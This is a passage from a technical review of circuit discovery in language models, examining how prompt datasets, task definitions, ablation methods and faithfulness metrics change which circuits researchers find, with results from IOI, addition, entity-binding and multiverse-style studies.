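An allowance of nine edits would cover replacing a few ambiguous sentences in a dataset of 100, but not switching from ABBA to BABA order or writing a new template, because either of those can change every prompt.

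## Does the definition of the task decide the circuit?

In a circuit study, the dataset stands in for a definition of the task, so two researchers can both study "addition" but use different sums. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, formally defines a task as a probability distribution over prompts and answers, and a subtask as one part of it, such as sums that require no carrying. By this definition, a researcher who adds three-digit sums to a dataset of two-digit sums has changed the task, even if they still call it addition.

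The usual search produces one circuit from whatever prompts a researcher supplies. To see what this can hide, Rai and colleagues first mixed unrelated tasks, then split tasks that researchers normally treat as one.

### One circuit for two tasks

Besides IOI and addition ("10 + 50 ="), they used two other tasks. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box A, the cup is in box B" and has to say what one of the boxes contains. In sequence completion, it continues a repeating list of names. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for each task with EAP-IG, keeping the top 5% of edges, and then repeated the search on prompts drawn half from one task and half from another. In Llama-3.1-8B, addition and entity binding gave these results:

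| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits are nearly useless on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit does at least as well as each of them does on its own task. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the model uses the same mechanism to add numbers and to look up what is in a box.

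The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the other two. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the one for addition, 55% are only in the one for entity binding, and 2% are in neither. Since all three circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit contains 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it is equally faithful on addition. Apparently, many of the addition circuit's edges were not needed for that level of faithfulness, so the mixed circuit could include edges for entity binding instead.

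This is possible because edge scores are averaged over the dataset. An edge that matters for only one of the tasks loses half its score in the mixed dataset, but it still ranks near the top because most edges score close to zero on both tasks. Faithfulness can't reveal the mixture because it measures only whether the remaining edges are enough to perform both tasks, and two separate circuits combined would pass that test.

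A search can merge two mechanisms without lowering faithfulness, but it doesn't always do so. Rai and colleagues tried EAP-IG on ten combinations of model and task pair, and every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. The mixture didn't have to be even, since in GPT-2 small the mixed circuit was as faithful on IOI as a dedicated one once IOI made up 40% of the prompts. But two of the nine combinations they tried with the cruder EAP method didn't show the effect. One of these was addition with entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on one task and 0.08 on the other.

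### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

The practical worry is that a single task already contains a mixture, since researchers are unlikely to mix addition and boxes by accident. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 task variants that keep the task's input-output rule but change its complexity, syntax or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested each circuit on the variants that differed from its own in only one respect.

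To decide whether a circuit from variant A transfers to variant B, they calculated

shortfall = (faithfulness of B's own circuit on B) − (faithfulness of A's circuit on B)

A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than chance differences between test prompts would explain. They estimated this margin by resampling the test prompts, and its median was 5.6 points, where a point is 0.01 of faithfulness. Over three models, they compared 136 pairs:

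| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mainly reflect that task. In the other three tasks combined, both circuits transferred in 15 of 35 pairs.

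One of the largest transfer failures came from changing which item the question asks about. Rai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B lists of eight objects in eight boxes. On questions about the eighth object, the circuit found on those same questions scored 0.93, while the circuit found on questions about the first object scored only 0.27. The eighth-object circuit scored at least 0.86 on every position, so whether a researcher found a circuit that covers the whole task would have depended on which object they happened to ask about.

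Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, give independent evidence that position matters. Suppose a model reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and must output who loves pie. It can use pie's position to fetch the name from the second clause, look up the name attached to pie, or follow a pointer to "Ann" set up earlier. To distinguish these mechanisms, they copied the activation at the end of one prompt into another, chosen so that each mechanism would give a different answer. All nine models they tested used a mixture. With lists of 20 clauses that each linked three items, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the two ends of the list but accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2 2B's behaviour in the middle. This could explain why circuits for the third and fourth positions fail on the eighth. It doesn't explain why the first-position circuit fails there too,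 since both ends rely on position.

Many of the 86 one-way results are weaker evidence of different mechanisms than they seem. In Qwen2.5-7B, Rai and colleagues replaced the comma between two boxes with a full stop. The comma circuit scored 1.07 on the full-stop prompts, but the full-stop circuit scored 0.53 on the comma prompts, compared with the comma circuit's 1.10. This counts as a failed transfer, but the full-stop circuit had scored only 0.45 on its own prompts, so its failure is weak evidence that punctuation changes the mechanism. The failures also vary widely in size. The two for addition fell short by about 3 points, compared with 66 for the boxes.

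The test is too lenient in another way, because a circuit fails only if its score is too low. Qwen's circuit for eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two boxes and passed, although it matched the full model badly. The margin for chance covers only the choice of test prompts, but a new sample of discovery prompts could also have produced a different circuit, as Méloux and colleagues found.

The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence for different mechanisms. The shortfalls in this table are in points, one for each direction:

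| Model | Variants | Shortfalls | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names or letters in IOI | 27 and 13 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names or letters in IOI | 14 and 10 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Names or letters in IOI | 8 and 27 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three people or filler text in IOI | 6 and 24 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First or eighth box | 39 and 18 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Third or eighth box | 54 and 12 | 0.46 |
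| Qwen2.5-7B | Fourth or eighth box | 30 and 6 | 0.48 |

Only the switch from names to letters broke both circuits in all three models. In the letter version, "Person X" and "Person Y" go to the store, and the prompt ends with "gave a drink to Person". The model could therefore use whatever followed "Person" earlier in the sentence, which it can't do with ordinary names. If it does, the switch changes the model's method as well as the labels.

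The overlaps would have predicted these results poorly. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for the seven failures.

### Sorting the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose a remedy that they call data-driven circuit discovery. Instead of averaging over the whole dataset, a researcher first groups the prompts by how the model processes them:

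1. Score every edge separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress these sets to 20 numbers per prompt and group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Find one circuit for each group in the usual way.

The method doesn't use task labels, but when Rai and colleagues applied it to mixtures of tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs that had failed in both directions, it put all of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts in a group dominated by their own variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants.

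For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. Even random splits can produce circuits with different strengths, so a researcher who finds different circuits for two groups still needs to compare them with random groups of the same sizes.

Sorting the prompts takes one decision away from the researcher but adds several others, including how many groups to use. Rai and colleagues had to specify how many variants each task contained, because the automatic rule typically gave ten groups for datasets with two or three variants. Researchers who don't know what their dataset contains can't supply this number. The number of groups also depends on the choice of algorithm. For the same mixture of tasks in GPT-2 small, four versions of the clustering step gave 6, 7, 7 and 12 groups. Someone also has to work out what each group has in common, as Franco and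 colleagues did when their circuits grouped by template.

### A circuit that outperforms the model

An earlier study of GPT-2 small, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024), found much more reuse. Wang and colleagues had already caused the model to make errors by repeating the indirect object's name in an IOI prompt, but they hadn't tested their circuit on such prompts. Nainani and colleagues did. They inserted "Mary was happy" before the sentence in which John gives something away, so that both names occur twice. In another version they also added "Mary sat on a bench". A procedure that removes repeated names should fail on both versions. In this table, faithfulness is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

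| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The extra sentences confused the model but hardly affected the circuit. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way they tested it:

1. In the full model, the heads that detect repetition respond to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". S-inhibition head 8.6 then divides its attention about equally between the two, so the model is less sure which name to avoid.
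2. The original circuit has a path into these heads only from the second "John", because no other name was repeated in the prompts that Wang and colleagues used.
3. The test replaces activity along every other path with an average, including the path from the second "Mary".
4. The heads now receive evidence only that John was repeated. They steer the model away from John, and it answers "Mary".

Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after the label S2 for the subject's second mention. The circuit succeeds because the ablation removes the misleading evidence. The researchers also had to know which name was the subject before they could decide which path to keep, so they effectively built part of the answer into the circuit. Nobody could have noticed this on the standard prompts, because those contain no misleading evidence.

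Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuits that the model uses on the new prompts. All 26 heads of the original circuit were still important. The original circuit had 110 edges. Adding 10 edges from the second "Mary" gave a faithfulness of 0.77, and adding 20 edges for the longer prompts gave 0.78, so the original edges make up 92% and 85% of the new circuits. The overlap is partly due to the procedure, since they started from the original circuit and restored missing paths. But they also patched the model's other heads and found no new name movers.

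The filler text that Rai and colleagues used has the same effect because it repeats Mary's name when it says she was talking on the phone. On these prompts, their standard IOI circuit in GPT-2 small scored 0.61, while the circuit found on the prompts themselves scored 0.56. In both studies, then, the original parts still worked when a sentence repeated the other name. S2 Hacking probably didn't inflate the score here, because the graph doesn't separate token positions, so an edge carries the signals from both names or from neither.

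Reuse of the same components is weak evidence of a shared mechanism if the model uses those components for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports an average overlap of 0.56 between the components in EAP-IG circuits for different tasks, such as addition and science questions. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. When the circuits consisted of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. However, the shared components were mostly MLP blocks, while the circuit that Nainani and colleagues studied consists of attention heads with known roles.

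### How many circuits does addition have?

Sun avoids choosing a circuit size by comparing the scores of all edges. Let ρ(s, t) be the correlation between the edge rankings for subtasks s and t. The model's circuit stability on a task is then

stability = average of ρ(s, t) over random pairs of subtasks

Sun divided addition in Gemma-2 2B into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. Linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families, including one for numbers of equal length, one for sums with a longer first number, and one for sums with a longer second number. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed a single family, and as the threshold approached 1, each became its own family. The number of circuits for addition therefore depends on how much similarity the researcher requires.

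The families still correspond to differences in the model's accuracy. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers, for example from eight digits plus two digits to two plus eight, sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Sun takes this as a sign that the model hasn't fully learned that order doesn't matter in addition. The evidence is a correlation in one model, so it doesn't show that the difference in circuits causes the errors.

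### Which changes break a circuit?

The results for Llama-3.1-8B cover the widest range of changes. Each cell gives the transferred circuit's faithfulness, with the score of the circuit found on the test variant in brackets.

| First and second variant | First circuit on second variant | Second circuit on first variant |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers or three | 0.90 (0.90) | 0.93 (0.93) |
| "10 + 50 =" or "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" | 1.00 (0.97) | 0.90 (0.93) |
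| Repeating sequences, simplest or most complex version | 0.89 (0.89) | 0.78 (0.70) |
| IOI in ABBA order or in the passive | 0.85 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.85) |
| IOI in ABBA or BABA order | 0.85 (0.99) | 1.01 (0.85) |
| IOI with two people or three | 0.57 (0.98) | 0.98 (0.90) |
| IOI with names or letters | 0.78 (0.92) | 0.79 (0.90) |
| First box or eighth box | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.79 (0.97) |

Rephrasing a sum, adding a third number, or making a repeating sequence more complex makes little difference to whether a circuit works. Circuits usually fail when the model has to find the answer in a different place, choose among more people, or handle another kind of label.

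Grammar is a poor guide to which prompt changes affect the circuit. The passive prompts end with "John was given a drink by", so Mary is the giver and the model is no longer identifying an indirect object. A strict definition of the task would exclude these prompts, but the active and passive versions were the only IOI pair in Llama for which both circuits transferred. Both versions fit the broader rule of naming the person who isn't the subject.

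In Llama and Qwen, the circuit found on prompts with three people did at least as well on two-person prompts as the two-person circuit did, but the two-person circuit fell short on three-person prompts. Searching on the harder version of a task is therefore more likely to produce a circuit that works on both versions, though it may exceed the full model's performance on the easier prompts.

Writing the numbers as words is much more disruptive than rephrasing the question. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared sums in digits with the same sums in English, Spanish and Italian words in 13 models. They selected the top 1% of units inside the MLP blocks for each format. The overlap with the units for digits was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, compared with about 0.005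 for random selections. But median accuracy also fell, from 87% with digits to 36%, 18% and 7%, so the low overlap may reflect failed attempts at addition as much as a different way of adding. Most models relied more on the units for digits when they got a sum in words right than when they got one wrong.

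## How much does prompt choice matter beside the other choices?

Rewording a prompt, drawing a new sample and redefining the task can all change the circuit a researcher finds. So can choices that seem to have little to do with prompts, such as the ablation method or the output metric. To find out which choices matter most, a researcher has to vary them together. Ajay Mahale did this in 2026 for IOI in GPT-2 small and found that the prompts mattered much less than the metric. The design comes from psychology, where researchers still disagree about how to interpret such experiments.

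### Running every defensible analysis

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). Their example was a menstrual cycle study by the team that had compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. The team reported that at peak fertility, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012).

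Steegen and colleagues listed other choices the team could reasonably have made, many of them taken from the team's own papers. There were five ways to divide the cycle, two ways to estimate when the next period would start, three ways to decide who was single, three rules for irregular cycles and two for women who were unsure of their dates. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent. Only seven of the other 120 gave a significant result, about as many as chance would produce.

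In the team's second study, 88 of 210 combinations were significant. The results depended a lot on whether a researcher counted women who had ticked a box for dating or being involved with one partner as single, counted them as attached or left them out. A better questionnaire would have removed that choice.

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) added a way to display and test the results. They sort the estimates from lowest to highest, plot them as a curve, and mark the choices that produced each estimate beneath it. A reader can then see whether, for example, all the high estimates depend on the same control variable.

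They tried this on a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of 1,728 specifications, 1,704 gave an effect in the predicted direction, but only 37 were significant. To see how many would be significant by chance, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and ran every specification on each shuffled dataset. At least 37 were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffles, so the original 37 were no evidence for the claim. A second finding had much stronger support. In an experiment with fictitious job applications, applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer calls from employers in all 90 specifications, and 85 of these results were significant.

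### A multiverse depends on its list

Experts can disagree about which specifications are defensible. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same three datasets about teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One team concluded that any association was small. The other doubted some of the first team's choices, made its own list of specifications, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being.

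Counting specifications can also mislead. If 80% of them agree, their answer doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of being right, because some specifications may be better than others and many are nearly copies of one another. Rohrer and colleagues also warn against mixing specifications that answer different questions, a problem that Del Giudice and Gangestad illustrated with their 1,216 analyses of inflammation.

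A researcher who wants to know the size of an effect shouldn't mix questions in one multiverse. Mixing them is more reasonable when the aim is to show how many different results somebody could have published, because researchers differ in how they translate a vague question into a precise one.

### The ablation method changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed that ablation choices, which are separate from the choice of prompts, can change a circuit's measured faithfulness. They list six choices that define an ablation, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what to replace the activations with, and which token positions to ablate. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices.

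Miller and colleagues then retested the original IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it in terms of edges but got their figure of 87% by ablating whole attention heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, which fits the description better, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower when they ablated at every token position, and when they replaced activations with those from one corrupted prompt instead of an average over many, although for edges the second difference wasn't significant.

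Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 1.0 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.5. Averaging over the prompts first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 150%, which average to 112.5%.

The prompts mattered in this test as well. The circuit scored consistently higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. It also scored higher when the ablation averages came from a larger set of corrupted prompts.

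A different score doesn't have to mean a different circuit, so Miller and colleagues also looked at tiny transformers compiled from known programs instead of trained. One of these transformers calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x, using an edge that carries only the position of each token. Replacing the edge's activation with zeros removes the position information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. But replacing it with the activation from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every prompt, so by this test the edge doesn't belong.

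Conmy and colleagues had included such edges in the correct circuit when they tested three discovery algorithms, and the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. All three algorithms replace activations with those from other prompts, or approximate doing so. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by this kind of ablation, all three found it perfectly.

Choosing an ablation method is partly a choice about prompts. Like patching, ablating with activations from other prompts leaves intact whatever the prompts share. In IOI, this includes the information that the next word should be a name, which zero ablation would remove. A researcher who writes more varied corrupted prompts changes what the ablation removes, even when using the same method.

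### One task, 15,840 specifications

Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* examines whether circuits could serve as legal evidence. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their systems' general logic. Mahale argues that a document based on a circuit has value only if a second competent analyst, using the same model and software, would file a compatible one.

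The preregistered study varied seven choices, with every option taken from a published implementation. It used seven objectives for scoring edges, seven ablation methods, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five random samples of prompts. Two of the ablation methods don't use corrupted prompts, so ablation and corruption together give 2 + 5 × 4 = 22 combinations. Combining these with the objectives, variants and samples gives 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 runs of circuit discovery. Applying four metrics and three thresholds to each run gives 18,480 specifications. A software fault made one objective crash every time, which left 15,840.

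For each specification, a rule selected a circuit of 10 to 10,000 edges based on the circuit's score on the metric. No circuit passed for 8,279 specifications, so only 7,561 (48%) produced one.

These circuits had a median overlap of 0.04. Differences in their sizes explain much of this low overlap. By Mahale's counts, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in 47% of the pairs, so the overlap in those pairs can be at most 0.04.

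### The flip rate

A short program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file. The statement gives where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible statements. The most common was "early layers, distributed", for 41% of the specifications, followed by "late layers, sparse", for 28%. An auditor who received both would have conflicting accounts of where the same behaviour happens in the same model.

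Mahale measured disagreement by the flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen specifications give different statements. If N is the number of specifications and n is the number that give a particular statement, then

flip rate = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all statements) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose that of ten specifications, five give one statement, three give a second and two give a third. The sum is 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28, and N(N − 1) is 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90 = 0.69. The modal share, meaning the share of specifications that give the most common statement, is 0.5.

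In the study, the flip rate was 0.73 and the modal share was 0.41. With nine equally common statements, the flip rate would have been about 0.89, so the specifications agreed more often than they would have by chance.

Mahale proposes a rule for regulators based on the modal share. A company could file a statement only if

modal share ≥ 1 − α

where α is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. At a tolerance of 20%, the most common statement would have to come from at least 80% of the specifications. None of the versions in the study passed, including a simple one with only two possible statements, which reached 73%. The company would also have to cite a source for every option, publish the program that turns circuits into statements, and report how many specifications it discarded.

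An advantage of the rule is that a regulator doesn't need to decide which specification is correct. But because the rule gives every specification equal weight, a company could influence the result by choosing which ones to list. In the example with ten specifications, adding 15 near-copies of the five that agree would raise the modal share from 0.5 to 20/25, or 0.8, which is enough to pass.

### Which choice matters most?

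To rank the choices, Mahale held each one fixed in turn, comparing only pairs of specifications that shared that choice. Suppose five of the ten specifications in the example used one metric and gave the statements A, A, A, A and B, while the other five used a second metric and gave A, B, B, C and C. Of the 20 pairs with the same metric, 12 disagree, so fixing the metric would lower the flip rate from 0.69 to 0.60.

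These are the results for the real specifications, starting from a flip rate of 0.732:

| Choice held fixed | Options that ran | Flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 4 | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| Ablation method | 7 | 0.701 | 0.030 |
| Objective for scoring edges | 6 | 0.702 | 0.030 |
| Threshold | 3 | 0.707 | 0.025 |
| Kind of corrupted prompt | 4 | 0.709 | 0.022 |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 0.723 | 0.008 |
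| Sample of prompts | 5 | 0.731 | 0.001 |

This table understates the effect of a choice with only two options, because about half of all pairs already share an option and fixing it changes less. Comparing pairs that share an option with pairs that don't is fairer. The flip rate is 0.59 for pairs with the same metric and 0.81 for pairs with different metrics. For the prompt variant, the rates are about 0.72 and 0.74, assuming that the two variants produced similar numbers of circuits. By this comparison, the metric still matters more than ten times as much as the prompt variant.

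However, the metric's lead may be partly a result of discarding specifications. One of the four metrics, comprehensiveness, measures how much ablating the circuit harms the model, and it led to only 13 discards out of 3,960. Sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works without the rest of the model and is the closest metric to faithfulness, led to discards in 78% of cases. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the remaining specifications instead of the planned 25%. Specifications that pass a strict metric may also resemble one another in other ways. If so, holding the metric constant would remove more than the metric's own influence.

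The corrupted prompt is also a choice about prompts, and it has more influence than its place in the table suggests. Mahale attributed 78.8% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size to the interaction between the ablation method and the kind of corruption, and only 0.7% to the metric. The effect of a corrupted prompt on circuit size therefore depends heavily on the ablation method, and fixing only one of the two leaves much of the variation in place.

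### Why circuit size distorts the results

Size wasn't one of the seven choices, because the selection rule determined it, but it affects all the pooled figures. A circuit's size helps determine whether it is described as sparse or distributed, so a circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 will usually get different statements even if both come from the same ranking of edges. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges got the same statement, almost certainly "early layers, distributed". Much of the contradiction between early and late layers is therefore probably a difference between large and small circuits.

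When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell from 0.73 to 0.27, a larger drop than from fixing any of the seven choices. Also removing the description of size from the statement, leaving only the layers, made almost no further difference.

Circuit size even reversed the comparison with random circuits. Mahale drew random sets of edges with the same sizes as the discovered circuits and gave them statements too. With all sizes pooled, the random circuits had a flip rate of 0.68 and appeared more consistent than the discovered ones, because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 components of GPT-2 small, which always leads to the same statement. With size held fixed, the flip rate was 0.42 for random circuits and 0.27 for discovered ones, so circuit discovery does find something about the model that random selection doesn't.

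The flip rate of 0.27 is an average across circuit sizes. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which account for 40% of the same-size pairs, never disagreed with others of their size. The flip rate among smaller circuits was about 0.45, so a researcher who reports a circuit of 10 to 2,000 edges can expect a rate much higher than 0.27.

### Do the circuits give the same answers?

The statements could differ even if the circuits all did the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) presents evidence that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. If so, a high flip rate would mean only that the search had picked different but interchangeable circuits.

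To test this, Mahale checked which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts on average, counting a prompt as agreement if both were right or both were wrong. But two circuits that are each right most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The study's kappa was 0.015, which corresponds to a chance agreement of about 59.7%. The circuits got similar numbers of prompts right, but knowing which prompts one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another would get right.

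This is good evidence that the circuits weren't interchangeable, but weaker evidence that the model has many different mechanisms for IOI, because some of the circuits hardly did the task. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. If a correct answer means ranking the right name above the other one, 51% is about chance, and two circuits that both answer at random will have a kappa near zero. Random answers can't fully explain the low kappa, since it was also below 0.05 at the sizes where the circuits were accurate. But accurate circuits make few mistakes, and those few may depend on how the researcher ablated the rest of the model.

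### Two prompt variants

*Explanation Multiplicity* doesn't describe the two prompt variants, beyond stating that every option came from a published implementation, so the low ranking of prompt choice is hard to interpret. If the variants were two wordings of the same sentence, a small effect would fit Franco and colleagues' finding that wording hardly affects IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. The small effect would be more surprising if the variants were ABBA and BABA order.

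Even then, the statements may have been too coarse to show the difference. A description that mentions only early, middle or late layers would probably be the same for both name orders, since head 9.9 copies the answer in both. A finer measure, such as the overlap between circuits of equal size, could rank the seven choices differently.

Two variants are also a small sample of the prompts a researcher might write. The study included seven ablation methods but far fewer templates than the 15 in the original IOI dataset, and it kept the task fixed. It did not test changing the number of people or replacing names with letters, which caused some of the clearest failures of transfer in Rai and colleagues' experiments. The result for the prompt sample is more convincing because it rests on five samples, but drawing new prompts from a fixed set of templates is also the mildest change a researcher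 can make.

Using another model could change the ranking too. Mahale has preregistered a smaller version of the study on Pythia-160M, with 924 runs of circuit discovery instead of 1,540. In that model, IOI circuits do vary with the wording of the prompt, so the same two variants could have a larger effect.

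## Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Much of the evidence that changing the prompts changes the discovered circuit comes from counting shared edges. But a model may contain many subgraphs that can perform the same task, and a search returns only one, so two circuits with few edges in common could describe the same computation. In that case, the choice of prompts would affect which edges a researcher reports but not what they should conclude about how the model works.

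### More than one right answer

Suppose 40 edges each add 0.1 to the logit difference, and a circuit needs a total of 2.0 to count as faithful. Any 20 of the edges meet that threshold, so there are about 138 billion faithful circuits of that size. Two of them picked at random would have an average overlap (intersection over union) of about 0.33, and some pairs would have no edges in common.

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if no amount of data can determine it. If a researcher can measure only the sum of two numbers, and the sum is 10, better measurements will never show whether the numbers are 3 and 7 or 4 and 6. Sampling noise is a separate problem, because more prompts reduce it. Two researchers with unlimited prompts and the same scoring method would get the same circuit, but only because they share that method's rule for choosing among faithful circuits. Someone using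 another method could get a different, equally faithful circuit.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this in networks small enough to try every possible circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every subgraph as its own network, and 85 of them made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. For example, a network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". On average, 536 readings fitted each circuit's activity, for a total of 45,543 across the 85 circuits.

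They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for a place in the network that behaved like it. Both of the XOR algorithms they tried fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, at least up to four gates. Language models use their parts for a huge number of tasks, so they may have fewer spare circuits for each task than these toy networks suggest.

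Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. They used gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, set all other edges to zero, and penalised the second search for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 0.04. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. Even without the penalty, 20 searches from different random starting points gave circuits with an average accuracy of 99.95%, and only 20 edges appeared in all of them. Sampling noise can't explain the differences among these 20 circuits, because only the starting point changed.

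Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms for IOI that are all active in normal operation. This is a stronger claim than their results support. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, although the model still had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should have been able to use it instead. Perhaps the 96 shared edges were vital, or other edges interfered. The searches may also have assembled subgraphs that can do the task in isolation but that the model doesn't normally use.

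One circuit of just three edges got 86.7% of the IOI prompts right. When Chen and colleagues banned those edges from the search, they could no longer find a good circuit for the full dataset, but they could still find good circuits for ABBA and BABA prompts separately. So the three edges seem indispensable only when the dataset mixes the two name orders.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

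*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests more directly whether different circuits do the same thing. In each prompt, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. It should continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data. Typical words in the top band are about 40 times as common as those in the bottom one. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single band, and a fifth condition mixed the bands. The rule for the answer was always the same, and the researchers matched the words for length across bands.

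They used ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they ran the search three times, each on a fresh set of words and prompts, which gave 75 circuits. In this table, the universal core is the edges that a model's circuits shared across all five conditions.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy of the universal core, as a share of the full circuit's |
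|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

Word frequency did change the circuits, since the difference between the two overlap columns is statistically clear in every model. But this effect is tiny compared with the differences between repeated searches on the same band. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. Across the five models, circuits from the same band still worked about equally well on one another's prompts, with accuracy averaging 99.0% to 101.7% of their accuracy on their own.

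Some of this variation is probably sampling noise. ACDC used 256 prompts for each circuit in the two smallest models but only 64 in the largest, so the larger models' low overlaps may be partly due to having less data. The researchers think both noise and non-uniqueness contributed, and say they can't tell whether the models contain several independent pathways.

The universal core did poorly by itself in the larger models. But in every model above 70 million parameters, keeping all the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the universal core had lost. The researchers left out the smallest model because it could barely do the task, with an accuracy of 30–67% depending on the band.

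The researchers also took the edges that seemed specific to one band and added them to the universal core. Accuracy on the other bands rose 81–97% as much as it did on the edges' own band. The circuits look specialised for rare or common words, but the edges that distinguish them help with all words, a mismatch the researchers call phantom specialization. However, the gain equals the whole gap between the universal core and the full circuit, so the added edges apparently included some that several bands shared, which makes the high percentages less surprising.

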